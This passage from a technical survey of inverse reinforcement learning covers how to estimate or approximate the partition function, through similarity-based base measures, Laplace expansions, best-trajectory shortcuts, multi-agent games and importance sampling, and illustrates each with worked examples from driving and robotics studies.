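The similarity s is a Gaussian function of the distance between two feature vectors, with width σ. The denominator is large where many trajectories have similar features. If the trajectories within each lane group have identical features and the groups are far apart, LESS divides the weight of each lane-keeping candidate by 90 and that of each lane-change candidate by 10. With equal rewards, each group then has a probability of 50%.

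Bobu and colleagues tested the model on people by showing online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw two additional, similar paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this group, the standard model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The group had only 37 people, so a rough 95% interval for the share who went left is 25% to 57%. The result counts against the standard model but doesn't distinguish LESS from a milder correction.

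In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated the data. The researchers then had 12 people guide a seven-joint arm carrying a mug, and repeated the inference with different random sets of trajectories in the denominator. For one demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the other model with sets of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the other model. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the tests with people measured consistency rather than accuracy.

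The main objection is that someone must choose the similarity measure. Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically, by finding the width that best describes the density of sampled trajectories, but the features remain the designer's choice. A constructed calculation for the lane example shows how much σ matters, with σ given as a fraction of the feature distance between the two groups:

| Width σ | Predicted lane changes at equal reward | Reward difference learned from 50/50 data |
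|---|---|---|
| Very small | 50% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 48% | 0.09 |
| 1/2 | 31% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 14% | 1.80 |
| Very large | 10% | 2.20 |

LESS is a maximum-entropy model with a different base measure, roughly uniform over features. In the quadratic example, where the feature is ‖u‖²/2, Z becomes 1/θ when σ is very small. Fitting the same data (d = 100, m = 25) then gives θ = 0.08 instead of 4. Both models match the average feature value of 12.5, but LESS predicts a standard deviation of 12.5, while the original model predicts about 1.8. The spread in the recordings can help decide between them.

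Wu and colleagues, discussed next, have a similar aim when they redistribute planner samples evenly in feature space. Importance weights address a different problem, correcting for how the samples were drawn after the measure over trajectories is chosen.

### Which trajectories were available

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares each recorded drive only with trajectories that have the same start and goal. The quadratic example shows why the goal matters. Suppose the controls must add up to a fixed total to reach the goal, and the smallest squared norm that achieves this is 15. The observed average is 25, so only 10 of it is avoidable. The conditioned model has 99 free dimensions and gives θ = 99/10 = 9.9. The unconditioned model gives θ = 4, which understates how much the driver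 cares about effort, because it counts the unavoidable 15 as if the driver had chosen it.

Conditioning has a disadvantage too. Any feature with the same value for every allowed trajectory cancels from the likelihood, so its weight cannot be learned. With the endpoint fixed, for example, we cannot estimate how much the driver wanted to reach it. If the endpoint was merely where the recording stopped, the model also wrongly treats it as the driver's goal.

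The same applies to safety constraints. Wu and colleagues keep only collision-free candidates because, they argue, drivers are solving a constrained problem. This is reasonable, but the learned reward then contains no information about how bad a collision is, so a planner that uses this reward must impose the constraint separately.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds with lava to test the effect of assuming the wrong set of trajectories. They measured how much true reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the right set. The average loss was 0.23 when the assumed set contained all the demonstrator's options plus a better trajectory that was unavailable to the demonstrator. It was 2.06 when the assumed set included such a trajectory but lacked some of the demonstrator's options. The median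 loss was zero in both cases, so a few very bad outcomes account for the averages. In those cases, the demonstrator had picked the least bad of several poor trajectories, but it was the worst in the assumed set, so the robot concluded that the demonstrator liked lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a larger assumed set, but a larger set did harm in one of their own examples. The demonstrator considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot inferred that the demonstrator had rejected the lava-free trajectory, and lost 0.67. Adding trajectories can also change the counts, as in the lane example. A larger set is safer when the added trajectories were real options for the demonstrator and the base measure keeps their number from affecting the weighting.

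### Rationality and the scale of the reward

All trajectories are equally likely when the rationality β is 0, and only optimal ones have any probability in the limit as β goes to infinity. When the reward is linear, demonstrations determine only the product βθ, so Wu and colleagues set β = 1 "without loss of generality".

This is exact for the plain likelihood, but they also penalise large weights, and the penalty acts on θ alone. In the quadratic example, subtracting 2.5θ from the average log-likelihood gives βθ = 3.33 when β = 1, as before, but βθ = 3.92 when β = 10. β therefore affects the result by changing the effective strength of the penalty. A Bayesian prior on θ also makes the result depend on β.

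Another convention restricts θ to length one, so β sets the scale. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) uses unit-length weights in one of its results and describes β as a value the designer sets. A wrong β can distort the trade-offs between features as well as the overall scale. In a constructed example with two groups of 50 controls, each group with its own effort weight, the unrestricted estimates are 4 and 2. With θ held to length one and β = 1, the best fit makes the first weight only 1.1 times the second, instead of twice. Setting β to √20, about 4.5, restores the correct ratio. It is safer to leave the length of θ free and rescale afterwards, or to estimate β too.

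### Random dynamics

If the dynamics are random, the set of trajectories includes outcomes that the demonstrator did not choose. One of two possible mistakes is to maximise the entropy of whole trajectories, which Gleave and Toyer show is the sum of the entropy of the actions and the entropy of the environment's transitions. Suppose one action has a single result, another has ten equally likely results, and all the rewards are equal. Maximising the total entropy gives the second action a probability of 10/11. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy". Maximising causal entropy leaves out this contribution and gives each action a probability of 1/2.

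The other mistake is to multiply exp(R) by the transition probabilities. This happens to give the right answer in the ten-outcome example, but not in the shortcut example from Gleave and Toyer. With no discounting, the safe path has weight e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed shortcut almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that a third of agents take the shortcut and that nearly all of them succeed, although half of those who take it fail. Making the penalty for failure worse than −100 barely changes the prediction. If the demonstrators all avoid the shortcut, a learner using this model would have to add a penalty for taking the shortcut itself. The causal model averages the reward over outcomes before exponentiating, which gives the shortcut a probability of about 10⁻²².

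Snoswell and colleagues defend the transition-weighted formula by deriving it as the feature-matching distribution closest to the natural dynamics. The derivation is sound, but it allows the distribution to change the odds of outcomes that no agent controls. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) notes that the best distribution over paths may not factor into the given dynamics and a policy. Causal entropy methods avoid this by optimising over policies, in which, as Alkır and colleagues put it, each action depends only on past states.

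The transition-weighted formula still appears in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and in the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues. How much harm it does depends on the size of the noise. One example is a single step x₁ = x₀ + u + w, where w is Gaussian noise with variance s² and the reward is −(θx₁² + u²)/2. The formula distributes the controls as if there were no noise and the weight on x₁² were θ/(1 + θs²). With θ = 4 and s = 0.5, this effective weight is 2, because the formula gives more weight to trajectories in which the noise happens to bring x₁ closer to zero. With s = 0.05, it is 3.96, and the difference hardly matters.

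## Laplace approximation around a demonstrated trajectory

Even with the set of trajectories and the base measure fixed, the integral over u is hard to compute because it is high-dimensional. The linear-quadratic recursion avoids this difficulty only when the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic. Few rewards are quadratic, but many are approximately quadratic near a single trajectory. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian that matches the integrand's height, slope and curvature at one point, and uses the Gaussian's integral in place of Z. Levine and Koltun use the demonstration as that point, so they don't have to solve a control problem during learning.

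### From a quadratic expansion to a likelihood

Let u be a demonstrated control sequence and ũ any other. Write g for the gradient of the total reward with respect to the d controls, and H for its Hessian (the d × d matrix of second derivatives), both at u. To second order,

R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u).

Suppose −H is positive definite, which means that the reward curves downwards in every direction. Completing the square then gives

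R(ũ) ≈ R(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½(ũ − u + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(ũ − u + H⁻¹g).

The last term integrates as a Gaussian with covariance (−H)⁻¹, and the other two do not depend on ũ. Hence

log Z ≈ R(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ log|−H| + (d/2) log 2π.

Subtracting this from R(u) gives the approximate log-likelihood of the demonstration:

log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The 2012 paper has |H| where it should be |−H|. When d is odd, |H| is negative if |−H| is positive, so log |H| is not a real number.

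R(u) has cancelled, so the reward enters only through its slope g and curvature H at the demonstration. The fitted quadratic peaks at u − H⁻¹g, and −½gᵀH⁻¹g estimates the reward the demonstrator lost by not being there. The slope term is the negative of this loss, so it is zero for a demonstration exactly on a peak. The curvature term, ½ log|−H|, is larger for sharper peaks. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the estimated loss by c but adds only (d/2) log c to the curvature term, so the weights cannot grow without limit unless the demonstrations are perfect. If nothing else fixes the scale of the weights, the average estimated loss at the best fit is exactly d/2. With 100 controls that is 50, and any other value means the optimiser has not converged.

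In the quadratic example, g = −θu and H = −θI, where I is the identity matrix. The slope term is −θ‖u‖²/2 and the curvature term is (d/2) log θ, which together reproduce the exact log-likelihood and its solution θ = d/m = 4. The expansion gives the same Z at every demonstration because the reward is quadratic. For other rewards, two demonstrations from the same start generally give different values of log Z(θ), although there is only one true value. A wide spread between them is a sign that the approximation is poor, and checking for it takes little computation.

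### Fitting the weights

For a linear reward, g and H are weighted sums of the gradients and Hessians of the individual features:

g = Σ_k θ_k g_k and H = Σ_k θ_k H_k.

The g_k and H_k depend on the demonstration but not on θ, so one can compute them once, by finite differences if necessary. Each fitting step then combines them with the current weights and, for each demonstration, solves one linear system and computes one determinant. The approximate log-likelihood is also concave in θ wherever −H is positive definite at every demonstration, because gᵀ(−H)⁻¹g is jointly convex in g and H and log|−H| is concave. Any local maximum in that region is therefore the global one, as with the exact likelihood.

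The dynamics enter through the derivatives, since a control affects every later state. Let J hold the derivatives of all the states with respect to all the controls. Levine and Koltun build it from the one-step derivatives A_t = ∂x_t/∂x_{t−1} and B_t = ∂x_t/∂u_t. If subscripts u and x mark derivatives of the reward with respect to controls and states taken separately, then

g = g_u + J g_x

H = H_u + J H_x Jᵀ + a term containing the second derivatives of the dynamics.

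Levine and Koltun drop the last term, which amounts to linearising the dynamics around the demonstration. The remaining terms have the structure of the linear-quadratic recursion, so one pass in each direction along the trajectory evaluates the likelihood in time proportional to T. Solving the full system instead takes time proportional to T³. Levine and Koltun found that the full version gave similar results. It is practical for short trajectories, taking roughly 10⁷ operations for the seven-joint arm over fifty steps.

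Computing the derivatives requires a known, differentiable model of the dynamics. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) lists the Laplace approximation among the ways to estimate Z, but uses samples instead so that the method can work without such a model.

Suitable starting weights can be hard to find because the Gaussian integral is infinite if the reward curves upwards in any direction at a demonstration. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with zero gradient and Hessian −I, and double its weight θ_r until −H is positive definite at every demonstration. They then drive θ_r to zero with the augmented Lagrangian method, which repeatedly maximises the objective with −½μθ_r² + λθ_r added. After each maximisation, λ falls by μθ_r, and μ increases tenfold if θ_r has not decreased. Forcing θ_r to zero too fast makes the Hessians nearly singular.

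A Cholesky factorisation is a worthwhile check that the matrix is positive definite, because it fails when the matrix is not. A positive determinant is not enough, since two upward-curving directions also produce one, and the formula then returns an ordinary-looking number for an infinite integral. It is also important to check that θ_r reaches zero, because leaving it at 1 in the quadratic example lowers the learned θ from 4 to 3.24.

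### Expanding at the demonstration or at the optimum

The alternative is to expand around u*, the best control sequence under the current weights. The gradient is zero there, and the log-likelihood of a demonstration u becomes

log P(u) ≈ R(u) − R(u*) + ½ log|−H*| − (d/2) log 2π,

where H* is the Hessian at u*. This version uses the actual loss of reward instead of an estimate from local derivatives. It also gives a single value of Z for all demonstrations from the same start. In exchange, it needs a new trajectory optimisation for every θ and every start, and the optimiser may find only a local peak.

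Expanding around the demonstration and expanding around the reward's peak give the same result when the reward is quadratic, but they can differ for other rewards. Consider a constructed example with one control u and reward R = −θ(u² − 1)², which has peaks of height zero at u = 1 and u = −1. The reward at a demonstration with u = 0.6 is 0.41θ below the peak, but the quadratic fitted there gives a gap of 3.7θ, nine times too large. At u = 0.5 the reward curves upwards for every positive θ, while demonstrations near the peaks require θ to be positive. A single demonstration at u = 0.5 therefore leaves the method with no solution, and the dummy weight can never reach zero. If the true θ is 10, about 0.3% of demonstrations fall in the upward-curving region between the peaks. Expanding at a peak avoids this problem and gives θ ≈ 9.5 with plenty of data.

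A typical draw from the model lies farther from the peak when there are more controls. In the quadratic example with θ = 4, each control is typically within 0.5 of its best value, but a sequence of 100 controls lies about 5 away from the best sequence. Almost no draw is close to the peak, so a local expansion at a demonstration works only if the reward stays nearly quadratic over that whole distance.

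Expanding at the demonstration has an advantage when the demonstration is good locally but not globally, as in Levine and Koltun's example of a driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route. Fitting an exact model requires accounting for why the driver didn't take the better route, which may distort the reward. The local method compares the demonstration only with small changes to it, so the poor choice of route doesn't cause this distortion.

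### Tests on navigation, robot arms and driving

Levine and Koltun tested this approximation in 2012 on a simulated point moving across a plane. The true reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits, plus a penalty on squared controls. The learner's features were 25 Gaussian bumps on a grid and the squared controls. Some demonstrations were globally optimal, and others came from a local optimiser with a random starting point. They measured how much true reward was lost by following the best path under the learned reward, averaged over 32 new starting points.

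The method converged to the right behaviour with both kinds of demonstration. Maximum-entropy learning on a grid did not converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, however many were used. The value-function method of Dvijotham and Todorov performed poorly in parts of the plane that the demonstrations did not cover.

Local slopes and curvatures can reveal a global reward here because the features are Gaussian bumps, which tie the height of the reward to its slope nearby. Demonstrations from many starting points also supply slopes across much of the plane. The test is easier than most real applications, since an optimiser produced the demonstrations without noise and the score does not depend on the scale of the reward.

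The next task was a planar arm with n links and a 2n-dimensional state. On two links, the researchers compared the grid of bumps with a much poorer feature set, the position of the arm's tip. Only a nonlinear variant of their method, which represents the reward as a Gaussian process (a smooth function interpolated between learned values), could learn from the tip position alone. As they added links, the quality of the learned reward hardly changed and computing time grew moderately. The value-function method's computing time grew exponentially, and the grid method was intractable beyond two links.

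For the driving test, people drove a simulated car with continuous steering, throttle and brakes. The nonlinear variant learned from sixteen 13-second demonstrations of each of three driving styles. The table compares paths generated from the learned rewards with held-out human drives from the same starting states. "Close" means within two car lengths.

| Style | Speed, learned / human (km/h) | Time close behind, learned / human (s) | Time close in front, learned / human (s) |
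|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgating | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun describe the learned and human statistics as similar, which is fair for the average speeds of the aggressive and evasive styles. But the learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the human one and never spends time close in front of another car, while the human tailgaters did so for 7 seconds. The human tailgaters may sometimes have overtaken. Overtaking is a choice between separate peaks of the reward, which a local expansion represents poorly, but the experiment does not show whether this caused the difference.

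### Using only the best trajectory

A simpler method finds the best trajectory u* for the current weights and uses R(u*) in place of log Z. In the gradient, the features of u* replace the expected features E_θ[f]. Kuderer and colleagues learned driving styles this way in 2015. In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) describe the best trajectory as a sample at zero temperature, meaning from a demonstrator with unlimited rationality. Hoegerman and Losey write the approximation as Z_max, the largest value of exp(βR), and say that Laplace's approximation can justify it.

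The justification is incomplete because the Laplace formula at u* also contains −½ log|−H*|. The constant (d/2) log 2π can be dropped, but the determinant depends on θ. In the quadratic example, the best control sequence is zero for every positive θ, so R(u*) = 0 and the shortcut returns θ = 0, the same result as omitting Z. Including the determinant gives θ = 4 again.

The same thing happens with any linear reward whose weights are all free. No demonstration can have more reward than the best trajectory, so the objective R(u) − R(u*) is never positive, and θ = 0 maximizes it by making it zero. The shortcut therefore requires a fixed scale, which can be set by choosing one weight in advance, for example. Even then the answer can be wrong. In the one-step example with the effort weight fixed at 1, the shortcut gave θ = 1.83 instead of 3 because it leaves out the square-root factor.

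Best-trajectory learning can still predict behaviour well, because the best trajectory depends on the ratios between weights and not on their scale. Xu and colleagues compared methods on 44,000 four-second highway trajectories from Massachusetts. Three seconds ahead, the average position error was 0.987 metres for their implementation of Levine and Koltun's method. Best-trajectory learning had an error of 0.786 metres with the same trajectory optimiser and 0.660 with plain gradient descent, while sampling from the model had an error of 0.637. On a second dataset with more interaction between cars, the errors at four seconds were 4.92 metres when assuming constant velocity, 4.53 for Levine and Koltun's method, and 1.87 for best-trajectory learning with the same optimiser.

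Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in prediction error to the Laplace approximation being inaccurate when the cost function is complex. Their results support this explanation for an expansion around the demonstration. They did not test an expansion around the optimum, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from the expansion point and how much from the determinant. Prediction error is also a poor measure of whether the weights have the right scale.

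### Whether high rationality removes the error

Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error from using Z_max vanishes as β goes to infinity. Their proof replaces the integral with a sum over finitely many trajectories, in which only the best one matters in the limit. In a continuous space, the neighbourhood of the best trajectory shrinks as β grows, and its size still depends on θ:

log Z(θ) ≈ βR(u*) − ½ log|−H*| + (d/2) log(2π/β).

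Leaving out the determinant changes the log-odds between two values of θ by an amount that does not depend on β. Differences in reward are multiplied by β, so they can exceed this error as β grows.

Hoegerman and Losey's example shows both effects. A robot sees a person hold a cup at angle s and must decide between two rewards. The first is highest when the cup is horizontal (s = 0) and falls by 5 per radian as s increases. The second is highest when the cup is vertical (s = 90 degrees) and falls by 1 per radian as s decreases. At 15 degrees, both rewards are equally far below their maximum, so Z_max gives each a probability of 50%. Integrating exactly gives the steeper reward 83% at both β = 5 and β = 25, because fewer other angles score well under it. The peaks lie at the ends of the range, so the factor that Z_max omits comes from the slopes rather than a determinant. At 20 degrees and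 β = 5, the probability of the steeper reward is 27% with the exact integral and 7% with Z_max. At β = 25, both probabilities are about 0.001% or less, so the error no longer matters.

So the claim holds for rewards with different best trajectories, except at demonstrations that fit both equally well, but fails for rewards that share a best trajectory. In the quadratic example, the demonstrator loses an average of d/2 = 50 units of βR at any rationality β, so the reward term never outgrows the determinant and Z_max returns θ = 0. In Hoegerman and Losey's three simulated robot tasks, Z_max was less accurate than a sampler that cancels Z, both at β = 5 and at β = 25, where the simulated people nearly always chose the best trajectory.

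### Several peaks

A Gaussian fitted at one point misses any probability elsewhere, but this is sometimes harmless. When the reward has two equal peaks, as in R = −θ(u² − 1)², the approximation leaves out half of Z, but a constant factor of 2 does not affect the learned θ. The estimate was 9.5 instead of 10 because of the shape of each peak, not because one peak was left out.

Now raise the right-hand peak by b, using a smooth feature that is flat near both peaks, and try to learn b. Let 90% of the demonstrations be near the right-hand peak and 10% near the other. If the peaks are narrow and well separated, the results are:

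| What replaces log Z | Learned height difference b |
|---|---|
| The exact value | 2.20 |
| A Gaussian at each demonstration | Every b fits equally well |
| A Gaussian at the highest peak | 0 |
| The sum of a Gaussian at each peak | 2.20 |

The feature has no slope or curvature at the demonstrations, so expanding there provides no information about b. With an expansion at the highest peak, a positive b lowers the likelihood of the 10% of demonstrations on the left, and a negative b lowers the likelihood of the 90% on the right by more, so the fitted b is zero. Both methods ignore how often people chose each route, so an engineer cannot use either to learn how much drivers prefer one side of an obstacle.

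Summing Gaussians fitted at each peak solves the problem of multiple peaks if one can find them all. Another solution is to model discrete decisions separately from continuous trajectories. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learns a different cost for each driving decision and uses the Laplace approximation only for the trajectories that follow from it. This works if each decision leads to a single peak and someone can sort the recordings by decision.

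### Kinks, limits and noisy recordings

Levine and Koltun say that their method is poorly suited to features with discontinuities. Even a kink, where the slope jumps, causes trouble. For example, if R = −θ|u|, then Z = 2/θ and the correct estimate of θ is one divided by the average of |u|. The curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, so no Gaussian fits at a demonstration. Replacing |u| with √(u² + ε²) for a small ε gives a finite answer, but expanding at the peak then returns half the correct θ, however small ε is. Expanding at the demonstrations is worse. With ε = 0.1, the estimated loss at u = 1 is about 50θ, while the true loss is about 0.9θ. Features with kinks are common in driving. For example, Xu and colleagues use the distance to the nearest obstacle, which has a kink wherever a different obstacle becomes the nearest.

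Active constraints also break the approximation, because the best trajectory then lies at the edge of the allowed region, where the slope of the reward need not be zero. Suppose a driver wants an acceleration of 2 but the car can deliver at most 1, so the reward is R = −θ(u − 2)²/2 with u ≤ 1, and let the true θ be 4. Fitting a Gaussian that ignores the limit attributes the shortfall to random error by the driver and gives θ = 0.70. Approximating the reward by a straight line works better at such a boundary. The integral is then exp(R) at the limit divided by the slope there, and the estimate becomes 4.6. Joint limits, torque limits and minimum distances to obstacles need the same treatment.

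Noise in the recordings affects the method through the controls. If positions recorded ten times a second have independent errors of 5 centimetres, accelerations computed from successive differences have errors of about 12 metres per second squared, which exceeds the hardest braking of an ordinary car. The driving then appears jerky, so every IRL method lowers the weight on comfort. For a non-quadratic reward, expanding at the demonstration adds a further error, because the slope and curvature of the reward are also computed at the noisy trajectory instead of the one actually driven. Smoothing the recordings first helps, but too much smoothing makes the driver look more careful than they were and raises the weights. Xu and colleagues had to reconstruct the controls for their second dataset by optimisation, and the resulting positions were off by 0.97 metres on average. This step may explain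 some of the Laplace method's poor result on that dataset.

### Interacting agents

The trajectories available to a car or pedestrian depend on what others nearby do. The easiest way to apply the Laplace approximation is to treat the other agents' recorded movements as fixed. *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors* (2019) does this for pairs of vehicles, integrating over the future of one car given the recorded trajectory of the other. The opposite extreme is to model all the agents as if a single controller steered them. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the maximum-entropy model to any number of players, covering cooperative games as well as Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

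*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extends Levine and Koltun's method to two agents who have separate rewards and choose their actions independently. The extended method expands each agent's reward around the recorded trajectories, then uses a joint backward recursion to compute a Gaussian policy for each agent, treating the other agent's action as random. In a simulated task with quadratic rewards and 2,000 demonstrations, it recovered both agents' true reward weights. The single-agent method, applied to the same kind of data, estimated the weights at between 61% and 78% of their true values. Rescaling could not correct these estimates because the shortfall differed between features.

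The assumption about coordination matters as much. When the simulated agents coordinated perfectly, the independent-agent method returned about half the true weights (0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0). Agents who coordinate can cancel out each other's deviations, so their individual actions vary more. In this test the variance was 1.9 times as large. Assuming independence makes the extra variance look like indifference, so the estimated weights are too low.

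Muench and colleagues also simulated a car yielding to a pedestrian, where the car's reward was not quadratic. They compared the policies from repeated expansion with those from value iteration on a grid. The average paths were close, but repeated expansion sometimes stopped at a local optimum and underestimated how much the car's movements would vary. This error is serious for reward learning because the spread of the movements determines the scale of the weights.

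In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) expand around the current equilibrium instead of the demonstration. For each set of weights, they linearise the dynamics, fit quadratic costs, solve the resulting game and simulate the solution, repeating these steps until the trajectories stop changing. They then draw trajectories from the Gaussian policies and average their features to estimate E_θ[f]. The features need not be quadratic, because the Gaussians are used only to generate samples.

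Mehr and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents avoiding collisions. Its feature distributions were usually much closer to the demonstrations than those from Levine and Koltun's method, which treated the other agents as obstacles. The test favoured the new method because its own model had generated the demonstrations. Mehr and colleagues also cut the trajectories into short pieces for the older method, because its computing time grew with the cube of the horizon in their implementation. The linear-time version from 2012 would have avoided this.

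The real data were 87 merges at one highway on-ramp in China. The game method predicted positions more accurately than the single-agent method, and about as well as an expert-designed car-following model fitted to the same data. The merging cars averaged 3.27 metres per second in the recordings, 3.37 under the game method and 2.95 under the single-agent method. The single-agent method was closer on the distance between the merging car and the one behind it, which was 7.4 metres in the recordings, 7.0 under the single-agent method and 8.7 under the game method.

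Newer work on games often avoids the Gaussian approximation of Z. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) describes a shift towards maximum likelihood with equilibrium conditions as constraints, and fits its own parameters by differentiating through a game solver. Such methods return a single estimate of the unknown parameters, whereas *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) trains a generative neural network with a game solver inside it to produce a distribution over them that can have several peaks. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) still cites both Laplace-based game methods.

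## Estimating the partition function from a fixed set of samples

Random sampling estimates the partition function Z as an average over random trajectories. It requires simulating trajectories and evaluating their rewards, but no derivatives, and it can account for probability mass that a Gaussian fitted at one trajectory misses. The simplest version draws the trajectories once and reuses them for every θ, but the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of controls.

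### Importance sampling

Let the samples τ₁, …, τ_M come from a proposal distribution with density q(τ). Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(R(τ, θ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(R(τ, θ)) / q(τ)] dτ.

The right-hand side is the average of exp(R)/q over draws from q, so we can estimate it by

Ẑ(θ) = (1/M) Σ_j w_j, where w_j = exp(R(τ_j, θ)) / q(τ_j).

The w_j are the importance weights. Dividing by q reduces the weight of samples from regions where q is large. The proposal q must be nonzero for every trajectory that contributes to Z, because Ẑ leaves out any region where q is zero.

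For a linear reward, differentiating log Ẑ gives a weighted average of the sampled features:

∇ log Ẑ(θ) = Σ_j w_j f(τ_j) / Σ_j w_j.

This estimate replaces E_θ[f] in the gradient. We only need to know q up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels. The features f(τ_j) do not depend on θ, so each new θ requires only M exponentials. Like the exact log-likelihood, the approximate one is concave in θ. Storing log w_j and subtracting the largest value before exponentiating prevents the overflow that rewards in the hundreds would otherwise cause.

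*Guided Cost Learning* points out that the ideal proposal q is proportional to exp(R). Every weight then equals Z, so a single sample gives Z exactly. But this q is the model itself, which depends on the θ we are trying to learn.

The average of Ẑ over repeated draws is exactly Z, but the average of log Ẑ is lower than log Z. Suppose Ẑ is equally likely to be half of Z or one and a half times Z. The two logarithms then average log Z − 0.14. Since the log-likelihood subtracts log Ẑ, sampling error makes the fit look better than it is. For large M the shortfall in log Ẑ is about (ρ − 1)/(2M), where

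ρ = E_q[w²] / (E_q[w])²

is the mean squared weight divided by the squared mean weight. It equals 1 for the ideal proposal and grows as q and the model move apart. Because ρ depends on θ, the shortfall has a slope and shifts the learned reward. It favours values of θ that the samples represent badly.

### The number of samples needed in high dimensions

Take the quadratic example with θ = 1, and draw each control uniformly between −3 and 3. This box contains 95% of the model's probability for d = 20 and 76% for d = 100, and the constructed calculation below concerns only the integral inside it. For a single control, the mean weight is ∫exp(−u²/2) du = 2.50 and the mean squared weight is 6∫exp(−u²) du = 10.63, with both integrals from −3 to 3. Their ratio is 10.63/2.50² = 1.70. The controls are independent, so the ratios multiply:

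ρ = 1.70^d.

That is about 41,000 for 20 controls and 1.2 × 10²³ for 100. (Ignoring the cut-off tails gives 3/√π ≈ 1.69 per control, or 37,000 and 7 × 10²² in total.) The relative standard deviation of Ẑ is √((ρ − 1)/M), so with 20 controls, a million samples give an error of about 20% in Z and about 10% in the learned θ.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* is one of several works that use ρ as the yardstick. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that for averages of bounded functions, having many more samples than ρ guarantees accuracy. This can be more than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the required number is roughly

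M ≈ exp(KL(P‖q)),

where KL(P‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model P from the proposal. They prove necessity by considering the estimate of Z itself. In the box example the divergence is 0.389 per control, so it too grows in proportion to d.

"Roughly" covers a wide range here, because the logarithm of P/q has a standard deviation of about 6.6 across trajectories for 100 controls, and the theorem does not establish what happens within a few standard deviations of the threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that P/q must almost always be small compared with M for a trajectory drawn from the model. The paper states this condition for probabilities of rare events, but it also applies to Ẑ/Z, which is an average of the same kind. The table gives approximate sample sizes for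 the box example.

| Criterion | 20 controls | 100 controls |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 2,400 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| M larger than P/q for 97.5% of the model's trajectories | 400,000 | 10²² |
| Standard deviation of Ẑ below 10% | 4 million | 10²⁵ |

The choice of criterion matters for 20 controls but not for 100, where every criterion requires more samples than anyone could draw. With 100 controls and a million samples, log Ẑ is typically about 16 too low, so Ẑ is too low by a factor of about nine million. Ẑ is correct on average only because very rare samples have enormous weights. The spread of the weights drawn does not reveal the problem, because those rare samples are missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a convergence test based on this spread is likely to report success by a sample size that does not depend on the problem.

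A Gaussian proposal does much better than a uniform one if its width is right. Suppose q is exactly the model at θ = 1, with 100 controls, and the learner then moves to other values of θ without drawing new samples:

| θ being evaluated | ρ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 360 |
| 2 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 9 × 10¹⁷ |

A proposal that is perfect for the initial θ is thus almost useless once θ has doubled. At θ = 0.5, the model spreads so much more widely than q that the importance weights have infinite variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error can still be moderate even then, so infinite variance is a warning that the estimate may be poor but does not prove it.

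The same work suggests tempering, which moves to the target through a series of intermediate distributions. If one could sample each intermediate model exactly, eight steps that each raise θ by about a fifth would lead from θ = 1 to θ = 4, with ρ at about 4 in every step. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, describe annealed importance sampling, a practical form of tempering that weights whole paths through the intermediate distributions. This method loses the main convenience of a fixed set, running the simulations only once.

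### Three early choices of samples

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn a reward without a model of the dynamics. Their base measure comes from a baseline policy, and the learned distribution has to match the demonstrated features only approximately. They draw samples by running some policy π, and the weight of each sample is

w_j = [U(τ_j)/π(τ_j)] exp(θᵀf(τ_j)),

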